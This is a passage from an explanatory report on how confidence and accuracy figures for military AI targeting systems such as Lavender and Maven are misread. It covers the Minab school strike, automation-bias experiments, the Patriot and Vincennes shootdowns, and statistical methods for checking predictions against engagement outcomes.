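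The 90% figure also depends on what "affiliated" means. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that its training data included civil defence workers under a loose definition of "Hamas operative". If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted civil defence workers as correct results. The 90% would then accurately measure the share of people who met that definition, rather than the share who were fighters.

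A correct identification could also lead the army to the wrong person. The officers said that Lavender relied partly on phones, which people in Gaza often changed or passed on. B. said that if a militant gave his phone to his son or older brother, the army would bomb that relative at home with his family.

B. spent about 20 seconds on each alleged junior militant before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. This check could not catch a man flagged by mistake. B. nevertheless defended the system, saying he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. His argument is serious because grief and anger distort judgement, but it compares the system only with a grieving soldier. The army could also have compared it with the slower investigation it had previously required for each human target.

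The Israeli military denies the central claims. The IDF told the Guardian that the system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. It said it uses no AI system to predict whether someone is a terrorist, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. It also told +972 Magazine that its tools are aids for officers.

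Some evidence contradicts the claim that no such predictive system exists. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence commander described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, though he stressed that people make the decisions. The military's statement about directives is harder to weigh against the officers' accounts, because it describes what analysts are required to do rather than what the officers said they did.

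RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. The officers' account of a precision check is detailed and plausible, but outsiders can't examine the sample.

### Why 90% accurate can mean 22% correct

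Lavender's 90% is easily confused with the share of all people the system classified correctly, which is a very different measure. If 3% of a population are fighters, and a classifier is right about 90% of fighters and 90% of everyone else, only 22% of the people it flags will be fighters. It will be wrong about most of the people it flags, as in the earlier example of the screened town.

| Classifier | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who are fighters |
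| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right about 90% of fighters and 90% of others | 2,700 | 9,700 | 22% |
| Right about 90% of fighters and 99.7% of others | 2,700 | about 290 | 90% |

To reach 90% precision in this population, the classifier has to rule out 99.7% of the people who aren't fighters. "90%" could therefore truthfully describe the systems in both rows, even though one has a false alarm rate more than thirty times the other's.

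The size of Lavender's list supports +972 Magazine's account that the system's 90% figure was its precision. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents. If the system had wrongly flagged 10% of those who weren't militants, it would have marked more than 200,000 people, or about 100,000 if it had screened only half the population. The list reportedly peaked at 37,000. But the sample included only people the system had flagged, so it can't show how many militants the system missed.

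The same arithmetic can turn a calibrated score into a misleading one. Developers often train a classifier on a set with many examples of what they are looking for, then use it where such cases are rare. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) deals with this problem. Its starting point is that a model's probabilities need updating when the share of each class changes. For two classes, the update is

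new odds = old odds × (odds of a fighter in the new population ÷ odds of a fighter in the old one)

If half the people in the calibration data were fighters, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that a person is a fighter. In a population with 3% fighters, the same score means odds of 9 × 3/97, or about 0.28 to 1, which is a probability of 22%.

Like the reweighting of calibration cases, the update fails if the same data come to mean something different, for example because fighters start to imitate civilians. It also requires an estimate of the share of fighters, which an army may not know. If the true share is 1% instead of 3%, the update should lower the same 90% score to 8%.

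### Where Maven's 60% comes from

According to the most widely repeated figures, Maven, the US targeting system, identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Military Times adds that Maven's rate drops below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, and attributes the figures to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. The figures are at least two years old. The Pentagon has since expanded both the software and its use, but it doesn't appear to have published newer figures.

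The Army was testing related software by 2021. Defense One's *How Well Can AI Pick Targets From Satellite Photos?* (2021) describes an exercise in which F-35 aircraft were to drop two bombs on range targets chosen by an AI tool. An enemy may hide its vehicles better than the targets on a test range are hidden. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. He was speaking about his field in general, so his estimate doesn't confirm Maven's figure.

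Military Times doesn't say whether the 60% is the share of real tanks that Maven finds or the share of its "tank" labels that are correct. The difference affects how people should work with Maven. Suppose Maven finds 60 of every 100 tanks and an analyst finds 84. If the analyst looks only at what Maven flags, the pair can find at most 60, fewer than the analyst would find alone. If both search all the images and their mistakes are unrelated, together they find about 94 (1 − 0.40 × 0.16). The real figure would probably be lower, because a tank under a net is hard for both to see.

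A system that is right 60% of the time can be perfectly calibrated if its average confidence is also 60%, so Maven's 60% success rate doesn't show that its confidence scores are wrong either. The drop in accuracy in bad weather is more worrying, because the scores may not fall with it. A label shown at 60% in fog would then be right less than 30% of the time. The published figures include no confidence scores, so outsiders can't tell whether this happens.

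These figures also don't justify always replacing the software with analysts. An analyst who is right 84% of the time but can examine only a tenth of the images will miss any tanks in the rest. Maven's supporters value it largely for its speed and reach, and a detector that is right 60% of the time can be useful if someone checks its detections before anyone fires.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Most of what is known about AI's part in the strike comes from unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. Their account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* credits the account to Bloomberg,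 so the many articles that repeat it aren't independent confirmation.

The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff entered the listing into Maven with other potential targets, and the site came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day.

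The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says the main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its replacement is years behind schedule. A separate check on the accuracy of target intelligence was optional, and it is unclear whether anyone did it for Minab.

The officials said that some staff at US Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in that data, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

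Former military officials blamed people for failing to update the data, according to Military Times. This is compatible with the investigators' account, since some people left the record wrong and others counted on software to detect the error. The officials also pointed to the rush to choose targets and to deep cuts in the staff who assess the risk to civilians. None of those staff reviewed the site, though nobody knows whether a review would have caught the error.

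The evidence doesn't show that a machine chose to attack a school, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out. According to the head of Central Command, whom the article cites, humans kept the final authority. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) still described AI's role as unresolved on 23 October. It is not publicly known whether Maven displayed any confidence score for the site.

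A confidence score would have offered little protection if it depended on the database. If a school is listed as a "Revolutionary Guard facility", a model that ranks targets by military value can process the entry correctly and still recommend the school. Its confidence could reflect how well the recommendation follows from the entry, but not whether the entry was true.

Small error rates in the records become serious when an army attacks many targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If each of 1,000 targets relied on one entry with a 99.9% chance of being correct, and errors were independent, the chance that at least one entry was wrong would be 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If each entry had a 99% chance of being correct, about ten would be wrong.

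A calibration test could miss such errors. Testers need a correct answer for every case, and if they took it from the same database, they would mark "Revolutionary Guard facility" as correct for the school. The model would score well for repeating the mistake, and temperature scaling would then fit its confidence to the wrong answers. Testers need answers from another source, such as recent images or people who know the site.

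The same applies to software that checks targets. According to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and these have caught some anomalies. Some targeting experts hope that automated comparisons with public services such as Google Maps will flag mistakes for people to review. The school in Minab had its own website, which could have contradicted the database if anyone had compared the two.

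## What people do with a displayed confidence figure

The investigators of the Minab strike had to work out afterwards how much the staff had relied on Maven. Experimenters can measure reliance directly by deciding beforehand when a machine's advice will be wrong and counting how often people follow it.

### Following random advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 558 people to play a drone operator. The first 135 were from a university and took part in a laboratory, and the rest took part online. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again and chose whether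 to fire a missile.

The researchers had reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children. The robot introduced itself as fallible, and its opinions were random.

| | Laboratory | Online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First answers that were correct | 72% | 65% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

Online participants were right less than half the time after the robot disagreed with them, which is worse than chance. They also reversed their decisions to fire or hold fire in about two-thirds of disagreements. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed 68% of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65% when a plain machine showed its answer in a text box.

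Participants had some reason to change their answers. They were on average only about 55% confident in their first answers, and those who switched had been less sure than those who didn't. Online participants also rated the robot better at the task than themselves, and anyone who believed that should have switched. This belief was wrong, but participants had little way to test it because nobody told them which answers were correct.

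The number of disagreements was a weak clue to the robot's accuracy. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with a person who was right 72% of the time in about four of the 12 rounds on average, rather than the six that occurred. But by chance, it would still have disagreed six or more times in about one session in six.

Holbrook and colleagues caution that their task bears no resemblance to real targeting and wasn't particularly stressful. The robot also showed no confidence figure, so the experiment shows how much people defer to a machine when they know nothing about its record. It doesn't test how they respond when they are told that record.

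### Telling people how reliable the aid is

A combat identification aid sends a signal to a target and waits for a friendly transponder to answer. If none does, the aid reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, had 24 participants use such aids in a simulation. They varied the aid's reliability and told half the participants how reliable it was. Those participants adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than those who had to work out the reliability for themselves. This is a good argument for telling users how reliable an aid is, at least when the figure is correct.

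In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a different task, telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People who knew a little were the most likely to over-rely on it, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge an aircraft by its wings and tail. They then received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

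When the AI was wrong on the easier images, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for factors such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the gap.

Skill is another possible reason. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%, which is barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment accounted for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

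In the experiment, the researchers expressed confidence in words, telling some participants that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and others that testing was still going on. Cadets changed 8.5% of their answers after advice from the adviser described as well tested, and 4.6% after advice from the other. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference. Taking the label seriously was sensible, but the researchers had randomised which advice was right. A statement of confidence can therefore influence well-trained people even when it has no connection with accuracy.

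### Does better calibration change decisions?

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) compared raw and corrected probabilities from the same neural networks. In one experiment, 150 American online workers each saw 20 rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 played loan officers and earned or lost a few cents depending on whether borrowers repaid. The correction reduced the expected calibration error from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8 for rain, and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans.

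Participants hardly reacted. They trusted the corrected probabilities no more than the raw ones, and their decisions followed both about equally closely.

The way the researchers measured decisions probably explains part of this. They calculated the correlation between probabilities and decisions, which shows whether people became more likely to cancel as the chance of rain rose. The correlation barely changes if somebody treats 90% as 80%, and the correction never reversed the order of two forecasts. Under the threshold rule, the same correction could change the decision itself. If the threshold for firing is 85%, correcting 90% to 80% means holding fire instead of firing.

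A different adjustment, which offsets how people distort probabilities, did bring decisions closer to the predictions. According to prospect theory, a theory of choice under risk, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the standard formula and the value Nizri and colleagues used for Americans, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, and a stated 5% feels like about 11%. To make a true 90% feel like 90%, a screen would have to show about 97%.

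Showing operators an inflated confidence figure would be dangerous. If the threshold for firing were 95% and the screen showed a true 90% chance of success as 95%, an operator who took the screen literally would fire. Anyone who later compared the displayed figures with results would find the system overconfident, because its designers had inflated the figures. It would be safer to display the unaltered figure and teach people what it means.

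Nizri and colleagues also describe a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which a model that overstated its confidence improved people's final answers. Overstating confidence can help when people give good advice too little weight, but it does harm when the advice is bad, as with the Air Force program that showed 90% confidence and was right about 25% of the time.

An accurate confidence figure may not improve the decisions people make with a model either. In a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, people predicted incomes from census data with a model's help. Seeing the model's confidence helped them trust it when it was likely to be right, but their final predictions were no more accurate. A low score, like a system's declining to answer, helps only if the person knows something the model doesn't.

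More recent results are better. In *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a review from the US Army Research Laboratory, Marusich, Files and colleagues cite work in which visual displays of a model's uncertainty made people more accurate and brought their confidence closer to their results. But they say it may be too soon to conclude that showing uncertainty is enough to make people rely on a model appropriately.

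All these experiments scored people against a right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers wrongly apply the idea of calibrated trust to problems whose goals and options are unsettled. Their argument resembles Pfaff's about plans. It doesn't weaken the findings on identifying aircraft, but it is a reason not to assume that a staff choosing a campaign plan would behave like people labelling pictures.

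### Ways to display uncertainty

A designer can present the same 87% in several ways.

| Display | Example | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage | 87% launcher | Doesn't say what the 87% is a share of |
| Frequency | Of 100 past objects with this score, 87 were launchers | Requires a record of similar cases |
| Category | High confidence | Different readers take it to mean different probabilities |
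| Range | 79% to 92% | Gives the reader more to interpret |
| Delayed advice | The operator answers first, then sees 87% | Takes time |

Frequencies, or counts of people, make it easier to see which group a number describes. In experiments that Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage published in 1995, students worked out probabilities such as the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. They solved 16% of the problems when the information came as percentages and 46% when it came as frequencies. An operator faces the same kind of problem when a system recognises 95% of fighters but most of the people it flags are civilians.

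Categories such as "high confidence" are quick to read, but Marusich and colleagues report that people disagree about what words like "probably" mean in numbers. A commander who takes "high confidence" to mean 95% will act differently from one who takes it to mean 75%. A published definition helps only if both commanders remember it.

**Ranges** show how much evidence a figure is based on. An 87% based on 15 past objects would appear as 62% to 96%, and one based on 1,500 as 85% to 88%. Even the narrow range would be wrong if the enemy had begun using decoys after those objects were recorded. Marusich and colleagues add that even experts misread displays of uncertainty, though practice with feedback improves people's performance.

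The position of the figure also matters. Neyedli and colleagues (2011) tested four displays for a combat identification aid in a simulated battle. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol combined the target's identity with the aid's reliability than when the two were shown separately. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) reports a similar result for a military map of targets that software had recognised. Users understood the situation better when labels always showed the probabilities than when they had to hover over dots to see them. The study had few participants and compared only two designs, but its result is plausible because an operator in a hurry may well not hover over the dots.

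**Delaying the advice** makes people think before they see the machine's answer. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment on searching medical images, in which people missed less when they searched for themselves before seeing the computer's marks. Delay is harder to recommend for missile defence, where the operator's own search may use up the time available to fire.

Delay also doesn't stop people from abandoning a correct answer. Holbrook's participants had all chosen an answer before the robot spoke, and most changed it when the robot disagreed. A first answer is more useful as a record. An air force could compare each operator's first and final answers with the truth to learn whether the advice was helping. Marusich and colleagues cite evidence that people who over-rely in one set of tasks tend to do so in the next, so the record might also identify operators who need more training.

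### Rejecting a useful system after one error

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, either their own or another person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. The model's mistakes put them off more than the human's larger ones.

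Marusich and colleagues report that people's trust generally responds more to failures than to successes. It should, up to a point, because in the earlier example of plans rated at 95%, it would take four or five successes to offset one failure.

Such a strong reaction to one error is unreasonable when the system has a long record. If a system has been right in 900 of 1,000 comparable cases, one more error lowers its rate from 90% to 89.9%. An operator who responds by working alone, and is right 75% of the time, will make about 15 more mistakes in every hundred cases. The exception is an error that reveals something new, such as the first jammed shell, because the earlier 1,000 cases may no longer be comparable.

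The high rejection rate in the cadet experiment appears to be very weak evidence of distrust. Kahn and colleagues report that participants rejected correct AI advice in about 44% of trials with cadets and 45% with civilians, but they counted a participant as following advice only if the participant changed an answer. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, with AI advice in about 44% of them, which makes 519 trials. The analysis covers 516, so it appears to include almost every trial in which the AI gave advice, even those in which it agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as rejecting the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

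Better evidence of aversion comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which tested a close replica of an AI targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants in two experiments were strongly averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations reduced this aversion and led participants to evaluate the algorithm's recommendations more thoughtfully.

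Some of that caution may have been correct. Under the threshold rule, the more harm a strike would do to bystanders, the higher the probability needed to justify it, so an operator should refuse more often when more civilians are nearby. Refusing is a mistake when the operator would have accepted the same recommendation from a human analyst with equally good evidence.

People may also have reason to treat a machine differently on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, one participant called the machine "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust it for advice. That distinction is reasonable for software that can estimate the chance of a hit but has no authority to decide how many deaths the target is worth.

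### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot. Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

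The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry into the Tornado found several contributing causes. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not just those that Iraq might have, and the Tornado's descent towards its airfield fitted it. The aircraft's transponder had probably lost power, so it didn't answer the battery's signal. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had concentrated on recognising threats, with little on spotting false alarms.

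A person approved the shot, but had almost no independent evidence. The battery's main communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, which cut the crew off from the wider air picture. They could recheck the same radar track and the same lack of a transponder reply. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. But waiting would have been a poor choice if the track had been a real missile aimed at their radar.

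The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust its software. The board thought this suited a heavy missile attack. But in the 2003 Iraq war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks.

With so many friendly aircraft, even a tiny error rate is dangerous. If the software recognised all nine attacks and mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms, and 31% of its missile classifications would be friendly aircraft. A crew who knew only that the software was right about 99.99% of aircraft could not have known how often its missile classifications would be wrong. The real risk of error was higher, because each aircraft could pass several of the some 60 batteries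 in the area.

The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with new software, displays and training. Of these changes, a link to other radars and to the air force's flight plans would probably help most, because it would give a cautious operator other information to check.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The Navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared their reports with the ship's recordings, which showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code.

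The misidentification began when an operator got a brief reading of a military code. The investigation concluded that the code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, where the airliner had taken off, because the operator's equipment was still set to that location. Others on the ship then reported that the airliner was descending. The investigation suggested that stress and fixation on the task had led them to distort the data unconsciously. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

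The recordings support the claim that the ship's Aegis combat system supplied the aircraft's correct altitude and transponder code, but the crew had to conclude from these that it was a civilian airliner. They don't support the stronger claim by Kahn and colleagues that Aegis itself correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The large displays did not show altitude, so an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small screen to see that the aircraft was climbing. An upward arrow beside the track would probably have helped more than a confidence score.

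Fogarty's report found that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from the combat system. Relying on the machine might therefore have saved the airliner, but would not have saved the Tornado. A general instruction to trust machines more, or less, would have made one of these two crews' errors more likely. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, whose case studies include Army and Navy air defence, look for remedies in training, design and procedure.

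### When review adds only a signature

Human review makes recommendations more accurate only if the reviewer rejects a larger share of the wrong ones than of the right ones. Let q be the share of recommendations that are right, a the share of right ones the reviewer approves, and b the share of wrong ones the reviewer approves. Then

share of approved recommendations that are right = qa / [qa + (1 − q)b]

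If a equals b, the answer is q, the same as it would be without any review. The table assumes a system that is right 90% of the time.

| Reviewer | Right ones approved | Wrong ones approved | Approved ones that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signs everything | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Rejects one in five at random | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Checks a second source | 95% | 30% | 97% |

An army could test whether its reviews work by putting known errors into the queue during exercises, such as a school listed as a barracks, and counting how many the reviewers catch. Showing that people sometimes say no is weaker evidence and can't prove that the reviews work, because the middle reviewer looks conscientious.

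Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves. The cadet study cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more over-reliance on consistently accurate aids than on aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose the system's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 70% to 20%. Errors that get through fall from 3% of recommendations to 1.6%, so the improvement is still worthwhile, but reviewers now catch errors in only 0.4% of recommendations, down from 7%.

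Faster targeting leaves people less time to look at anything besides the confidence figure. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. She also describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the software had flagged each target.

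Spending ten minutes on each of 5,000 targets a day would take 833 hours, or about 104 people working eight-hour shifts. If twenty people shared the work in 12-hour shifts, each would have just under three minutes per target. But 5,000 is the number of targets the system can process, not the number of strikes anyone approved, and one man's account can't show how common his habit was. A quick final click may also be harmless if analysts spent hours on the target beforehand. The same doubt applies to reports of 20-second approvals under Lavender, and according to the cadet study, the early accounts of decisions in seconds are probably wrong.

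On 16 September 2026, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that judgement may become procedural when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them.

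Faster targeting can also increase total harm even if each decision gets better. A Carnegie Endowment essay from May 2026 treats the growing scale and speed of attacks as an effect of this software separate from its influence on the people who approve the attacks.

The time a reviewer needs depends on what there is to check. At Minab, looking up the school's own website might have taken a minute or two, while a reviewer could have spent an hour rereading its database entry without finding the mistake.

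## How to check predictions against engagement results

In a war, unlike in an experiment, nobody knows from the start which advice is wrong. To find out whether engagements that its software gives a 90% chance of success succeed about 90% of the time, an army has to collect the outcome of each engagement as it happens, and it should decide how to score outcomes before the first one arrives.

### Before the engagement

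The software should save each prediction automatically when the operator sees it. A record that depends on someone pressing a button during an attack, as Patriot's did in 1991, will have gaps, probably in the most confused engagements. The entry for one strike might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Prediction | 87% chance of success |
| Stated result | The launcher cannot fire for 24 hours |
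| Deadline for scoring | 48 hours after the strike |
| Software | Version of the model and date of the target database |
| Conditions | Night, light rain, target under trees, no jamming detected |
| Weapon and crew | One guided bomb, crew on its first deployment |
| Operator | Estimated 70% before seeing the figure, then approved |

The operator's own estimate allows the army to calculate a Brier score for people and software on the same cases.

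The entries on conditions and crew matter because a success rate may apply only to unusually easy cases. GAO's *How Well Do The Military Services Perform Jointly In Combat?* (1984) describes a 1977 test of the Maverick, a heat-seeking missile for attacking tanks. Four better-than-average pilots flew every mission, mostly in excellent weather, over one small area where they could follow the same landmarks to the targets each time. There were no friendly troops on the range, so the pilots never had to tell them from the enemy. The hit rate from that test is weak evidence of how an average pilot would do over a crowded battlefield, but a reader who saw only the hit rate wouldn't know that.

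Staff also have to define success before they know the result, because people can defend different counts of the same tests. In a 2006 test of the American defence against long-range missiles, the interceptor struck its target a glancing blow but didn't destroy it. Grego recounts that the Pentagon counted this as a successful intercept, while its director of testing scored it "a hit, but not a kill". By mid-2014 the system's record was therefore 9 successes in 17 tests (53%) by the Pentagon's count and 8 in 17 (47%) by Grego's. The Pentagon had also stated in a fact sheet that an intercept wasn't a primary objective of the 2006 test. That could be a reason to leave the test out, which would make the record 8 in 16 (50%).

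The same goes for rules about which engagements to leave out. The Maverick testers had no formal criteria for discarding data as flawed, and GAO thought this might have biased their conclusions. The testers also didn't fully report the problems they found, such as the difficulty of hitting a target about as warm as the ground behind it.

### Scoring the outcome

The people who score an engagement should receive images, other evidence and the definition of success, but not the prediction. If a blurred photograph might show either a wrecked launcher or a scorched one, a scorer who knows the software predicted a 95% chance of success is more likely to call it wrecked. Scorers also shouldn't know whether a person or a machine recommended the strike.

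Two people should score each case separately. How often they agree, after correcting for chance, shows how clear the evidence is. If each scorer called 80% of strikes successful at random, they would still agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so agreement in 80% of cases is only 12 percentage points better than chance.

Whoever scores the engagements has to be able to answer "unknown", which the Army's scoring of Patriot mostly didn't allow. An army can then report the success rate twice, first counting every unknown as a failure and then counting every unknown as a success. If the software rated 50 engagements at 90%, and 30 succeeded, 10 failed and 10 are unknown, the success rate lies between 60% (30 of 50) and 80% (40 of 50). Leaving out the unknowns would give 75%, which is right only if the unknown cases succeeded as often as the others. Strikes that leave no visible trace may well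 have failed more often.

A prediction can sometimes be judged even when some outcomes are unknown. Here, even the most favourable count, 40 successes in 50, is well below the predicted 90%. If the true rate were 90%, 40 or fewer successes would occur by chance only about 2.5% of the time. If the software had predicted 75%, these results could not have shown whether it was right.

### Sorting the results

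Analysts should next group the results by predicted success rate and by the countermeasure the weapon met. The results below are invented.

| Predicted success rate | No jamming | Jamming | All engagements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60–80%, average 70% | 21 of 30 (70%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 25 of 40 (63%) |
| 80–100%, average 90% | 54 of 60 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 62 of 80 (78%) |

The predictions were accurate for engagements without jamming but far too high for those with it. Someone who looked only at the last column, or at a summary such as expected calibration error, might conclude that the software was about ten points too confident and lower every prediction by that much. The predictions for engagements without jamming would then be too low, and the others would still be far too high.

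The groups soon become small. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%, so the upper jamming result doesn't show that 70% was wrong. Eight in twenty are compatible with 19% to 64%, which does rule out 90%. Analysts should also list the groups beforehand, because if they try twenty groupings at the usual 5% error rate, about one will look miscalibrated by chance.

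Staff must record any jamming before anyone knows the outcome. If they look for signs of jamming only after a miss, the jammed group will contain too many failures and the unjammed group too few. The software will then seem more accurate in clear conditions than it is.

### What ten engagements can show

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result. For nine successes in ten, it runs from about 55% to 99.7%. At a true rate of 55%, nine or more successes would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and at 99.7%, nine or fewer would be equally rare. Grego stresses that "confidence" in this sense comes from the statistics of the test programme, not from a subjective feeling about the weapon. It is also unrelated to a model's confidence score.

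| Result | 95% interval for the true rate |
| --- | --- |
| 9 of 10 | 55% to 99.7% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% |
| 45 of 50 | 78% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

If a commander's threshold for firing is 75%, nine successes in ten engagements aren't enough to show that the weapon meets it. Even a perfect record of ten isn't enough. Showing with 95% confidence that the true success rate is at least 90% takes 29 successes without a failure, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Showing that it is at least 99% takes 299.

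These intervals assume that engagements are independent and that the true rate stays constant. Both assumptions often fail in war, so the real uncertainty is usually greater.

### A test that can stop early

Commanders may need to know only whether a system that predicts 90% success achieves about that rate or a much worse one, such as 70%. They rarely need the exact rate. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed an efficient way to answer such questions, called a sequential test. It updates the odds after each result and stops once they favour one answer strongly enough.

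The odds that the true success rate is 70% rather than 90% start at 1. A failure is three times as likely at 70% as at 90% (0.30/0.10), so each failure multiplies the odds by 3. A success is less likely at 70% (0.70/0.90), so each success multiplies them by about 0.78. After two successes and a failure, the odds are 0.78 × 0.78 × 3, or about 1.8.

For error rates of 5% in each direction, the army concludes that the rate is 70% when the odds reach 19, and that it is 90% when they fall to 1/19. Three failures in a row are enough to reach the first limit, because each failure triples the odds and 3³ is 27. Reaching the second limit takes twelve successes in a row, or seventeen successes if there is also one failure.

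On average, the test takes about 17 engagements if the true rate is 70% and about 23 if it is 90%. The real averages are a little higher, because the last result usually moves the odds past the limit rather than exactly to it. A test with the number of engagements fixed in advance would need about 40 to achieve the same error rates.

The test compares only those two rates. If the true rate is about 81%, the test takes about 31 engagements on average and is equally likely to favor either rate, so a result favoring 90% does not prove that the true rate is exactly 90%.

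The test still works when the software's predictions vary, as they usually do. For an engagement rated at 80%, the army can compare 80% with 60%. A failure then multiplies the odds in favor of 60% by 2 (0.40/0.20), and a success multiplies them by 0.75 (0.60/0.80). Multiplying the factors from all the engagements tests whether the software is generally about twenty points too confident.

Staff should keep to the stopping limits. An analyst who recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after every engagement and stops as soon as it excludes 90% will wrongly judge an accurate system to be inaccurate more than 5% of the time, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm.

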